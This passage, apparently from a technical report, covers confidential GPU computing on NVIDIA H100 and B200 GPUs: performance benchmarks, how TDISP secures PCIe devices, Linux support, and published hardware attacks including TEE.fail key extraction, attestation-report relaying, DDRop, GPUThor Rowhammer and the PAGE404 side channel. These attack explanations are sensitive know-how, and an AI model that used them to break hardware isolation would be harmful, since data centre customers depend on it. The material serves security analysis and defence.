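The table shows how long 64 GB of weights would take to reach a GPU at several rates. The three B200 rates come from Asad and Grunseid. People still quote NVIDIA's 2023 figure, though it is now out of date.

| Transfer | Rate | Time for 64 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 in confidential mode, NVIDIA's 2023 figure | about 4 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| B200 in confidential mode, test of different transfer sizes | about 10 GB/s | 6.4 seconds |
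| B200 in confidential mode, separate bandwidth test | 3.5 GB/s | 18.3 seconds |
| B200 with confidential mode off | 51.6 GB/s | 1.2 seconds |

Asad and Grunseid don't explain why their two confidential rates differ so much. Staging makes loading about 5 times slower at the higher rate and about 15 times slower at the lower one.

Neither delay matters much for a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but they matter far more for a server that keeps switching models or moves part of the KV cache to main memory when the GPU fills up. Asad and Grunseid advise customers to keep both the weights and the cache on the GPU.

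Small transfers are much less efficient. At 4 KB, the rate fell to 0.13 GB/s, or about 31 microseconds per transfer. Preparing the cipher takes 3 to 6 microseconds however small the transfer is.

### The delay in starting each GPU program

Once a language model is loaded on the GPU, it exchanges little data with the CPU, but producing each token takes a long series of short GPU programs, and the CPU normally starts each one separately. On one B200, starting a program took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 microseconds with it on.

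Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, in vLLM, which sent about 185 commands for each step of the calculation. The extra delay of about 12.3 microseconds per command adds almost 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. The measured output fell by one third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

Encryption itself used only 0.5% of the CPU's time in this test, so faster encryption would barely help. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted command channel to the GSP. Gu and colleagues expected CUDA to start work through SEC2 or the copy engines instead, and the timings don't show which account is right.

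The remedy is to send fewer commands. A CUDA graph records a series of GPU programs so the CPU can start them all at once. In a test program with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2,644 microseconds to 6,358. With the whole step in one graph, it rose only from 2,500 to 2,589. Real serving software gains less because it usually splits each step into many graphs. vLLM was already using graphs when it sent those 185 commands.

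SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each finished token back to main memory while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. With 64 requests in progress, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

Asad and Grunseid moved this copying to a separate thread. The time per token fell from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, which matched the time with confidential mode off. They also report that their changes reduced the performance loss from 35–39% to under 1%, but those two results come from different models, so the time per token is better evidence that the change worked.

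### Which workloads lose the most

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single H100 in Google Cloud. The table below combines its results with those from the B200 server.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 1 H100 | 15.0% fewer tokens per second |
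| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 1 H100 | 17.5% fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 34–39% fewer |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 2–3% fewer |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% fewer, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 B200s | About 3% fewer |
| The same model and software, answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14% fewer |
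| Training a model with 41 billion weights | 8 B200s | 13% more time per step, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The H100 paper gives its losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower rate, measured in confidential mode. These percentages therefore show how much extra capacity a company would need to produce the same number of tokens.

The H100 also took longer to begin an answer in confidential mode, by 21.8% with Mistral and 27.8% with Qwen. These delays depend heavily on the load. In another test with 32 or 48 requests in progress, Mistral's first token arrived sooner in confidential mode, although total output was still lower.

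The larger model, Qwen, also reached its limit earlier with confidential mode on. Its throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests and 0.84 completed requests per second, compared with 40 simultaneous requests and 1.01 per second with the mode off. A company that tested only a lightly loaded server might therefore buy too few GPUs.

The software may explain as much of the difference in the table as the GPU does, so the table doesn't show that Blackwell has solved a problem with the H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith didn't measure where the time went, and a standard serving program on a B200 lost more than either of their models did. Nemotron lost little even with standard SGLang because each of its steps depends on the one before, so SGLang never overlapped the copying with computation in the first place.

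Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they report both good and bad results. They also used the same server, disks and GPUs for both modes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is a best case. NVIDIA names the same two main causes of delay: starting work securely and moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

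Computation inside the GPU hardly slows down, because the compute engines work on plaintext. Large matrix multiplications on the B200 ran at normal speed. In some tests the GPU used less power, because it spent more time waiting. Confidential mode reserves about 700 MB of the B200's memory, which leaves a little less room for the KV cache.

### The separate cost of encrypted NVLink

Encrypting the links between GPUs adds its own delay. In tests on four B200s, large copies lost 11–18% of their bandwidth, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For the operation that adds up partial results from all the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10%, but their bandwidth figures, 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, work out to a loss of 16%.

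This explains why MiniMax lost more when its answers were short. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing a prompt than while generating each token of the answer. A long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed, since each exchange involved fewer GPUs.

How a customer divides the model among GPUs may also affect the loss. Attention is the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones. When the researchers split MiniMax's attention calculations between two GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B without splitting attention, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. Splitting attention plausibly explains the difference, but the two tests also used different models and different numbers of GPUs.

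### How TDISP gives the GPU access to private memory

TDISP needs a trusted manager at each end of the PCIe connection. The GPU's manager is part of its firmware. Williams (2025), in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, explains that the server's manager is either firmware on a separate security processor, as in AMD's SEV-TIO, or software in a protected CPU mode, as in Intel's TDX Connect and Arm's CCA. The host can send requests to the server's manager but can't change how it works.

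Suppose a customer wants a GPU to read a model's weights straight from the confidential VM.

1. **Identification.** The two managers set up a session with SPDM, the standard that the H100 already uses for its key exchange. The GPU proves its identity with certificates. The host carries the messages.
2. **Link encryption.** The managers install keys at both ends of the PCIe link. From then on, circuits at each end encrypt and authenticate the traffic. This part of the standard is called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).
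3. **Locking.** The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the VM, and the GPU enters the locked state. The hypervisor can no longer change security settings unnoticed, but the GPU can't yet send or accept trusted traffic.
4. **Checking.** The VM requests the GPU's certificates and measurements, along with a report on the address ranges that the GPU offers. The change notes of the Linux kernel (2025) stress that the host only transports these messages and doesn't belong to the VM's trusted computing base.
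5. **Acceptance.** If the evidence is satisfactory, the VM accepts the GPU, which moves to the run state. The IOMMU now admits the GPU's requests to that VM's private memory.
6. **Transfer.** The GPU reads the weights directly from private memory. The link hardware encrypts them on the way, so the guest driver doesn't have to encrypt them or copy them to a staging buffer.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the VM checked the GPU before the GPU was locked, the hypervisor could change a setting between the check and the first transfer.

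The H100 has to block the guest driver along with the hypervisor because it can't distinguish their requests. With TDISP, the CPU marks the VM's requests as trusted by setting a bit in each packet, called the T-bit, to 1. It doesn't set this bit for the hypervisor's requests, and IDE's authentication exposes any attempt to alter it in transit. The GPU could then let the customer's driver read the weights through a BAR while blocking the hypervisor.

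The GPU still needs a firewall to enforce that decision. If its firmware left the customer's memory open to unmarked requests, encrypting the link would not protect that memory, because the hypervisor's request would be valid.

### If the hypervisor changes a locked GPU

A hypervisor could try to redirect the customer's requests by moving one of the GPU's BARs after the VM has accepted the GPU. HIX prevented this by making the root complex discard the change. Under TDISP, the GPU itself reacts to the change. *PCI/TSM*, a proposed Linux patch, explains that changing a security-sensitive setting on a locked device puts the device into an error state.

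The VM must then stop using the GPU and repeat the process, starting from locking. The hypervisor has interrupted the work, but it could already do that by cutting the power. To keep the weights secret, the GPU must also refuse to reveal them in the error state and wipe them before the host can configure it again, much as the H100 does during a reset. The customer relies on the GPU's maker to implement both protections correctly.

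The hypervisor could instead try to use the IOMMU to redirect the GPU's DMA. To prevent this, TDISP systems keep a separate set of IOMMU resources for private memory. According to the Linux notes, the locking step ties the GPU to these resources for one VM. On AMD servers, the IOMMU also still checks who owns each page, so another device can't use the permission that the VM gave to the GPU.

### Fewer encryption paths, but a more powerful GPU

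The security argument for TDISP may be stronger than the speed argument. Gu and colleagues found unprotected headers and completion signals in the staged paths. With TDISP, the queues could stay in private memory, the link would encrypt everything that crosses it, and the hypervisor would have no staging buffer to watch. Someone with a probe on the link could probably still see when data moved and roughly how much.

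Some of the software moves into the server's security manager instead of disappearing. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) describes extensions that let Intel's TDX module, the trusted software that protects confidential VMs, handle SPDM and IDE. A mistake in that code could affect every confidential VM on the server.

TDISP also requires the customer to trust the GPU more. With staging buffers, a GPU running malicious firmware can misuse the data it receives but can't read the VM's private memory. Once the VM accepts the GPU under TDISP, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write that memory. Unless something restricts it to certain pages, a malicious GPU could steal the customer's disk encryption key or alter the guest operating system.

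How much this matters depends on what else is in the VM. If a VM only serves a language model, its most valuable contents are the weights and prompts, which the GPU receives anyway. A hospital that keeps its patient database in the same VM has much more to lose, but it could run the database in a separate VM and send the model only the records it needs.

Attestation also matters more under TDISP. Today, an impostor device that passes the check receives only what the customer sends it, but with TDISP it would also gain access to the VM's memory. In *coco/TSM*, K.V (2026) proposes Linux patches for Arm that compare evidence supplied by the host with fingerprints from trusted firmware and enable DMA only if the check succeeds.

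### How much time TDISP could save

None of the B200 or H100 tests used TDISP, so the gain is still an estimate. The 64 GB of weights could load in little more than a second if encrypted links ran almost as fast as unencrypted ones. The delay in starting GPU programs might also shrink, because the driver would no longer have to encrypt each command. A customer with well-tuned software would notice little difference while the model was running, because only a few per cent of lost speed is left to recover, and some of that loss comes from NVLink, which TDISP would not affect.

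The largest benefit may be for services that use several servers. Some read the prompt on one server and write the answer on another, so they must move the KV cache between them quickly. GPUs normally exchange such data directly with a network card, but in confidential mode the data must go through the CPU and the staging buffers on both servers. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore the direct route if both the GPU and the network card support it.

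### Support in late 2026

TDISP needs support from the server, the GPU and the guest's software. Linux 6.19 added the first parts of this support. It can encrypt the PCIe link on AMD servers and has a framework for adding the rest (KernelNewbies, *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026*, 2026).

In this release, a device still lacks direct access to private memory, so it has to use memory that the host can read. Link encryption therefore does not yet meet the goal of keeping the host operating system from spying on DMA traffic, although KernelNewbies writes that it does. Williams says only that link encryption may protect against interposers that record the traffic.

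*PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four phases of the work on Linux. The table shows how far the public work had come by mid-August.

| Phase | What it adds | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link encryption, set up by the host | AMD's version is in Linux 6.19; Intel's was under review in July |
| 2 | Locking and accepting a device | AMD posted patches in February and Arm in April |
| 3 | Direct access to private memory and protected access to the device's registers | Not yet merged |
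| 4 | Full attestation with certificates and measurements | Not yet merged |

Customers should wait for all four phases because attestation comes last, and a system with only the first three could give a GPU access to private memory before the VM could properly check the GPU.

Intel had hoped for faster progress. Xu's patches from March covered only link encryption and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called quite aggressive. Tng (2026) was still reviewing them in *coco/tdx-host* on 6 July. According to *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, the main TDX change in Linux 7.2 was the ability to update the TDX module without restarting the server. In July, the second phase was still on a separate branch of the Linux kernel developers' project, and the kernel log for confidential computing drivers shows no merge of TDISP or TDX Connect between June and 18 August.

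A cloud company could build its own kernel from AMD's patches without waiting for an official release. One of these patches stops Linux from forcing accepted devices to use staging buffers. But the company would also need a GPU and GPU driver that support direct access, and Asad and Grunseid report that this support was not yet shipping for their B200 server.

Intel's plans remain vague. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026), a February draft, states that it is a work in progress and implies no commitment to a product. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists TDX Connect among Intel's planned improvements but says Intel has given no date. In October 2026, *CVM-Store* (2026) still described TDISP as not widely available commercially. Customers who rent a confidential GPU in late 2026 should therefore expect staging buffers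 and check whether their serving software has the changes that make them tolerable.

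## Attacks outside the threat model: TEE.fail, DDRop and GPUThor

Before customers send a model to an H100, they check two attestation reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. An attacker can collect the model without touching the GPU's protected memory by forging the CPU's report or by getting into the confidential VM, which holds the session keys. TEE.fail and DDRop carry out these attacks with a small circuit board attached to the server's main memory, while the GPU's firewalls keep working as designed.

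### TEE.fail: stealing the key behind the CPU's report

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, uses an interposer between a memory module and its slot to record all traffic between the CPU and that module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

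The CPU encrypts what it writes to a confidential VM's memory, so the interposer captures only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For example, if a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, the interposer might record 7C for one and A1 for the other. An attacker who works out that 7C means "yes" can read every later answer at that address without the key.

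The researchers exploited this weakness in an enclave that Intel supplies, whose signing key vouches for a machine's attestation reports. To make a signature, the enclave picks a secret number *k* and processes it a few bits at a time, fetching a matching entry from a table in memory each time. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the encrypted entries, saw which ones the CPU fetched, and pieced *k* together. The signature follows the formula

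*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *d* is the signing key, *h* is a fingerprint of the signed message, and *r* and *s* are the two numbers that make up the signature. (The arithmetic uses remainders, as in the key exchange between the driver and the GPU.) Only *d* and *k* are secret, so anyone who knows *k* can calculate *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*. One signature was enough.

The attacker also needs control of the host's software, because the interposer monitors only one of the server's memory channels and the host has to place the right data there. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, states that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. Updates don't prevent the attack. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying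 they took keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status".

AMD's newest server CPUs can hide a confidential VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, which stops software attacks that rely on reading it. A probe on the memory bus can still read the ciphertext, and TEE.fail used one to extract a signing key from an encryption library running inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine.

### Borrowing a report from another GPU

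The stolen key belongs to an Intel CPU, but the researchers also used it to get past NVIDIA's protection. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia* explains that the GPU's report isn't tied to a particular confidential VM, so an attacker can borrow a genuine report.

Suppose a customer wants to load a language model onto a protected H100, and the attacker has the stolen key and two computers. One has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The other has an unprotected GPU and an ordinary virtual machine, which the host can read.

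1. The customer contacts the ordinary virtual machine, asks for both reports and sends a random number to prove that they are new.
2. The attacker passes the number to the genuine H100 on the other computer. That GPU includes the number in a valid report, which the attacker sends back.
3. The attacker writes a CPU report with the measurements the customer expects and signs it with the help of the stolen key.
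4. Both reports pass, and the customer sends the weights to the ordinary virtual machine.

The random number shows that the GPU's report is new, but not which computer the GPU is in. The H100's firewalls are on, but the memory they protect contains none of the customer's data.

In a genuine confidential VM, the driver would set up an encrypted session with the GPU and could check that same GPU. The forged CPU report makes the customer trust a VM where the attacker can replace any of that software.

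Chuang and colleagues tried this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged programs in TDX virtual machines, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without protection.

### Would binding the two reports help?

The obvious fix is to include the other device's identity in each attestation report. Intel describes the CPU and GPU as independent trusted environments that normally need two attestation services, and it offers a single service that checks both. This saves the customer some work, but two genuine reports can pass a joint check and still come from different computers unless the reports contain something that links them.

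A link in the CPU's report wouldn't stop TEE.fail. The attacker can sign any CPU report, including one that names the borrowed GPU.

A link in the GPU's report would work slightly better, with the GPU including a fingerprint of the virtual machine's public key so that a report made for one machine would be useless to another. But the GPU would have to get that fingerprint from the software connected to it. An attacker who controls the computer with the genuine H100 could connect software that supplies the fingerprint of the fake virtual machine's key. The link would therefore stop attackers from using a report from a stranger's GPU, but probably not one from their own GPU.

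Binding still helps against attackers who can't forge CPU reports. If the confidential VM is genuine, binding would let a remote customer confirm that the GPU's report describes the GPU the VM is using, without relying on the VM's software to check this correctly.

A more thorough solution would give the GPU a key that the confidential VM never sees. Graviton allowed this, because the customer's trusted software could run on the customer's own premises and agree on a key directly with the GPU. On the H100, the guest driver holds the session keys, so anyone who impersonates the confidential VM gets the data.

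Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where the hardware is. A customer could accept only CPUs listed as being in physically secure buildings, so a key stolen from any other machine would be useless. Some services have begun to do this. It is probably the best available defence, but it requires the customer to trust whoever runs the building and whoever keeps the list.

### DDRop: making a server read old data

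TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, alters it. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 worth of parts, not counting development and assembly. It drops chosen writes to main memory without the CPU detecting the loss, so the old data stay in place.

The old data still decrypt correctly because the CPU wrote them with the right key. The H100's copy engines count messages to catch such replays, but the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP has no such counters. Adding them would create substantial overhead, because the CPU would have to store and check one for every piece of memory it protects.

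The attacker needs one short visit to install the board and then works entirely through the host's software. The board runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow the server down, which made them easier to notice.

On Intel servers, DDRop targets the page tables that trusted firmware keeps for each confidential VM. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries to it. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps old contents that the attacker prepared. The attacker starts their own confidential VM, and these old entries let it access any address in the server's main memory.

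De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine, which let the hypervisor request the machine's memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, because the attacker could only scramble the encrypted setting, which then decrypted to "on" or "off" at random. They then restored the original setting, and the victim kept running with an unchanged attestation status. Intel's stronger integrity mode, which isn't the default, prevents this attack.

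It doesn't prevent the second use, in which the attacker starts a backdoored virtual machine and replaces its recorded measurement with a trusted machine's. The CPU then puts a genuine signature on a report containing the false measurement. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Neither demonstration involved a GPU, but a hypervisor that can read the confidential VM's memory can take the weights and the GPU's session keys.

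Binding the two reports together would not prevent an attack that uses a false measurement. The attacker could connect the back-doored virtual machine (VM) to a genuine H100 in confidential mode on the same server. Both reports would carry valid signatures and name the right devices, and the customer would send the model to a VM the attacker controls.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel (2025) repeated its earlier statement that physical attacks like TEE.fail are out of scope. In its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said that it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs with an update.

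The companies had said before the attacks that their threat models did not cover attacks of this kind. They designed the protection for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep strangers away from the servers.

The objection is that many customers buy confidential computing because they don't trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the purpose is to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so that a cloud provider can't see what its customers compute. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point and list people who might get the necessary few minutes with a server, including technicians, contractors, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, and a government that can compel access.

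NVIDIA relies on the CPU maker to protect main memory from interposers, but both CPU makers say they don't provide that protection, so none of the three companies promises to stop the attack. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a reply to TEE.fail.

How much this exclusion matters depends on which attackers the customer fears. A hospital that rents a GPU from a large cloud company may worry mainly about a flaw in the hypervisor. It can reasonably accept the exclusion of DDRop, which requires someone to open the server it uses. The risk is much greater in the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied, because some of them let anyone join with a machine at home, where a possible attacker has physical access to it.

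TEE.fail is harder to exclude, even for the hospital, because the attacker can carry out the physical part on any suitable Intel server, including one bought for the purpose. The attacker can then use the stolen key remotely against a customer whose own server sits in a locked data centre, as long as the attacker controls the hypervisor there and the customer accepts reports from any genuine Intel CPU.

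Vendors respond differently to software attacks on the same CPU features. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an April 2026 attack that a malicious host can carry out without physical access. It manipulates the connections inside an AMD CPU so that writes setting up SEV-SNP's table of page owners silently disappear. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory. AMD gave the flaw an official vulnerability number and released firmware updates.

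Fabricked and DDRop both threaten confidential VMs by causing writes to be lost. AMD fixed Fabricked, which needs only software, but declined to fix DDRop, which needs a circuit board. XCA's *Mior* (2026), published only months later in September, describes a similar flaw that lets an attacker use software alone to redirect the reads and writes of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. These software-only attacks are within the threat model, and they may be a greater danger than physical attacks to someone renting a GPU from a well-guarded data centre, because a hypervisor can use them to get the GPU's session keys without anyone entering the building.

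### A voltage attack on an older NVIDIA chip

The GPU also holds secrets that physical attackers want. A 2026 voltage attack targets the fuses of the GA100, the chip in NVIDIA's A100. Such attacks generally disturb a chip's power supply at a chosen moment so that a circuit misreads a value or skips a step.

The H100's fuses hold the secret that the GPU uses to prove its identity. An attacker who extracted that secret from one H100 might be able to sign false GPU reports instead of borrowing real ones. NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

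The GA100 is an earlier chip and never had the H100's full confidential mode, so an attack on it doesn't show that this is possible on the H100. The attacker would also have to work on the GPU's own board, which is more conspicuous than slipping an interposer under a memory module. The result is still a reason to test the H100's fuses, since customers have to rely on NVIDIA's claims about how well it protects those fuses.

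### GPUThor: changing memory without writing to it

Other attackers need no physical access to the server. They rent time on the same GPU as the victim, or get the victim to run code they wrote. That code can then use a Rowhammer attack to change memory it has no permission to write.

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in rapid succession makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and some of their bits flip. If those rows hold a victim's data, an attacker can corrupt it by reading only the attacker's own memory. A firewall that checks the address of each request doesn't block this attack, because no request contains the victim's address.

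To prevent this, memory chips look for rows with unusually heavy use and refresh their neighbours. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this defence by mixing reads of the target rows with decoy reads and timing them carefully. It read each target row up to 6.6 times as often as earlier GPU attacks did.

They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards from the Ampere generation, first with error correction off. The rate in the table is an estimate from four banks (separate blocks of memory) on each card. The double and triple flips are groups of two or three flips that fell within 16 bytes of each other in those banks.

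| Card | Flipped bits per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

NVIDIA had advised customers to turn on error correction, which was enough against earlier attacks because they flipped only single bits. This can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two, but three can be "corrected" to the wrong value. The simplest code with these properties stores every bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000. If three of those bits flip, the result is a group such as 0111, which is read as a 1 with one wrong bit.

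- If one copy flips, the memory reads 0001. Three copies still say 0, and the circuit restores 0000.
- If two flip, it reads 0011. The circuit can tell that something is wrong but not what the original was.
- If three flip, it reads 0111. The circuit assumes that the single 0 is the mistake and "corrects" the group to 1111.

NVIDIA's code is far more compact, adding about one byte for every 16 bytes of data, but it fails in the same way. When Lin and colleagues caused a triple flip on the A6000 with error correction enabled, the GPU flipped a fourth bit, recorded a successful correction and kept running.

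In four banks of that card, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and the one silent error. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers estimate that such an attack would make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

The attack also used bit flips to give an ordinary program full administrator rights on the host computer. A flipped bit in a page table can make an entry point to the wrong page, such as page 13 (1101 in binary) instead of page 5 (0101). If the attacker has arranged for page 13 to hold another page table, the program can edit that table and reach any memory. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

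The attacker could use even detected errors, because the GPU lets programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds before it stops them. The takeover worked with detected errors only when the IOMMU was off, but with the silent error it worked even when the IOMMU was on.

The researchers could test the takeover with error correction turned on only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud company that didn't let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates this result by reporting that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction on. The results in the table suggest that the A5000 would do worse than the A6000 and the other two would do better.

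NVIDIA's security notice of 21 August 2026 advises using error correction and the IOMMU together, monitoring error counts and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, told its members that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem and that GPUs with several users should be prioritized. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning sign, but Lin and colleagues found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and that a silent error looks like a successful correction.

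### Rowhammer on a GPU in confidential mode

None of the four cards supports confidential mode. Lin and colleagues didn't test an H100, which uses a different type of memory called HBM. The only HBM card they tested, an A30, showed no flips. Members of the same group wrote in 2025, on the website for their earlier attack *GPUHammer*, that the H100 wasn't affected at the time. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers point out that a card without flips may only need a different attack pattern. On the A6000, the rate rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year.

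Even if bits in the H100's memory could be flipped, a customer with a whole GPU in confidential mode would not share it with another customer who could attack. The host can't start programs on the GPU because the command queues are in the protected region. It can still read the unprotected region through a BAR, so in principle it could try to disturb protected rows just across the boundary. Nobody appears to have tried this, and reads over PCIe are probably too slow for it. They could also affect only the few protected rows nearest the boundary.

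Hostile code inside the customer's own virtual machine is a more realistic danger. For example, the customer might install a software package that someone has tampered with. If that package could corrupt the GPU's page tables, it might read another program's data in the protected region, such as the prompts of other users of the same service.

The firewalls would then limit the damage, though they can't stop the bit flips. On the A6000, the attacker used the corrupted page tables to write to the computer's main memory. On an H100 in confidential mode, compute engines can't write outside the protected region, and the CPU blocks the GPU from the VM's private memory. With TDISP, the GPU will be able to write to that private memory, so the same bit flip could give an attacker control of the whole VM. GPU makers should establish whether their memory resists Rowhammer before customers start giving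 GPUs this access.

### PAGE404: leaks between partitions

Cloud companies can also divide one GPU among several customers with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which gives each customer a separate share of the GPU's memory and processors, called a partition. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that information leaks between partitions on the GH200, a module that joins an Arm-based Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU.

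GPU programs on this module can use the CPU's memory directly. After a program has read from one area of that memory 256 times, the driver moves the data to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. The GPU counts these reads with 256 counters that all the partitions share, each covering a 2 MB area.

A spy can exploit this by reading its own memory 254 times, waiting, and then reading it twice more. If the customer in the other partition uses many areas of memory during the wait, the GPU reassigns the spy's counter to that customer. If the data don't move after the last two reads, the spy knows that the other customer has been busy.

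The partitions also share a driver, which gives the spy a second source of information. The driver takes longer to move the spy's data when it is also serving another user, and the pattern of delays differs from program to program. In both cases the spy never tries to access the victim's memory, so address checks can't stop the leak, just as they can't stop Rowhammer.

The researchers used the delays to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they learned the patterns on one provider's machine and used them on another's. For one small model handling one request at a time, they estimated the combined length of the prompt and answer to within 4.6 tokens on average, but they didn't recover any of the text.

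Two cooperating programs in different partitions can also use the shared counters to pass messages, at about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of the bits wrong. A program with access to a secret could use this to send it to a program in another partition. A short encryption key would take a fraction of a second to send. The channel is too slow for stealing a large model, since 9 billion one-byte weights would take about three months.

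NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers say their attack doesn't need a shared link. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA says, but its point about NVLink doesn't address the shared counters and driver, and many customers would expect separate partitions to hide which model they run.

The attack doesn't apply to a customer who has a whole GPU in confidential mode, because the spy needs its own partition of the same GPU. The customers in the experiment ran their programs in containers on one operating system, under a driver that the host controlled, so a hostile host could have read everything without measuring delays. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's VM. The GH200 can't be set up this way because its Grace CPU doesn't support confidential VMs.

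The same leak could still matter to a company that rents a whole GPU and divides it among its own users. It could also return with Vera Rubin, whose CPUs and GPUs share memory in a similar way. If NVIDIA allowed several confidential VMs to share one Rubin GPU, each would need its own counters as well as its own memory, and NVIDIA would have to build that separation into the chip.
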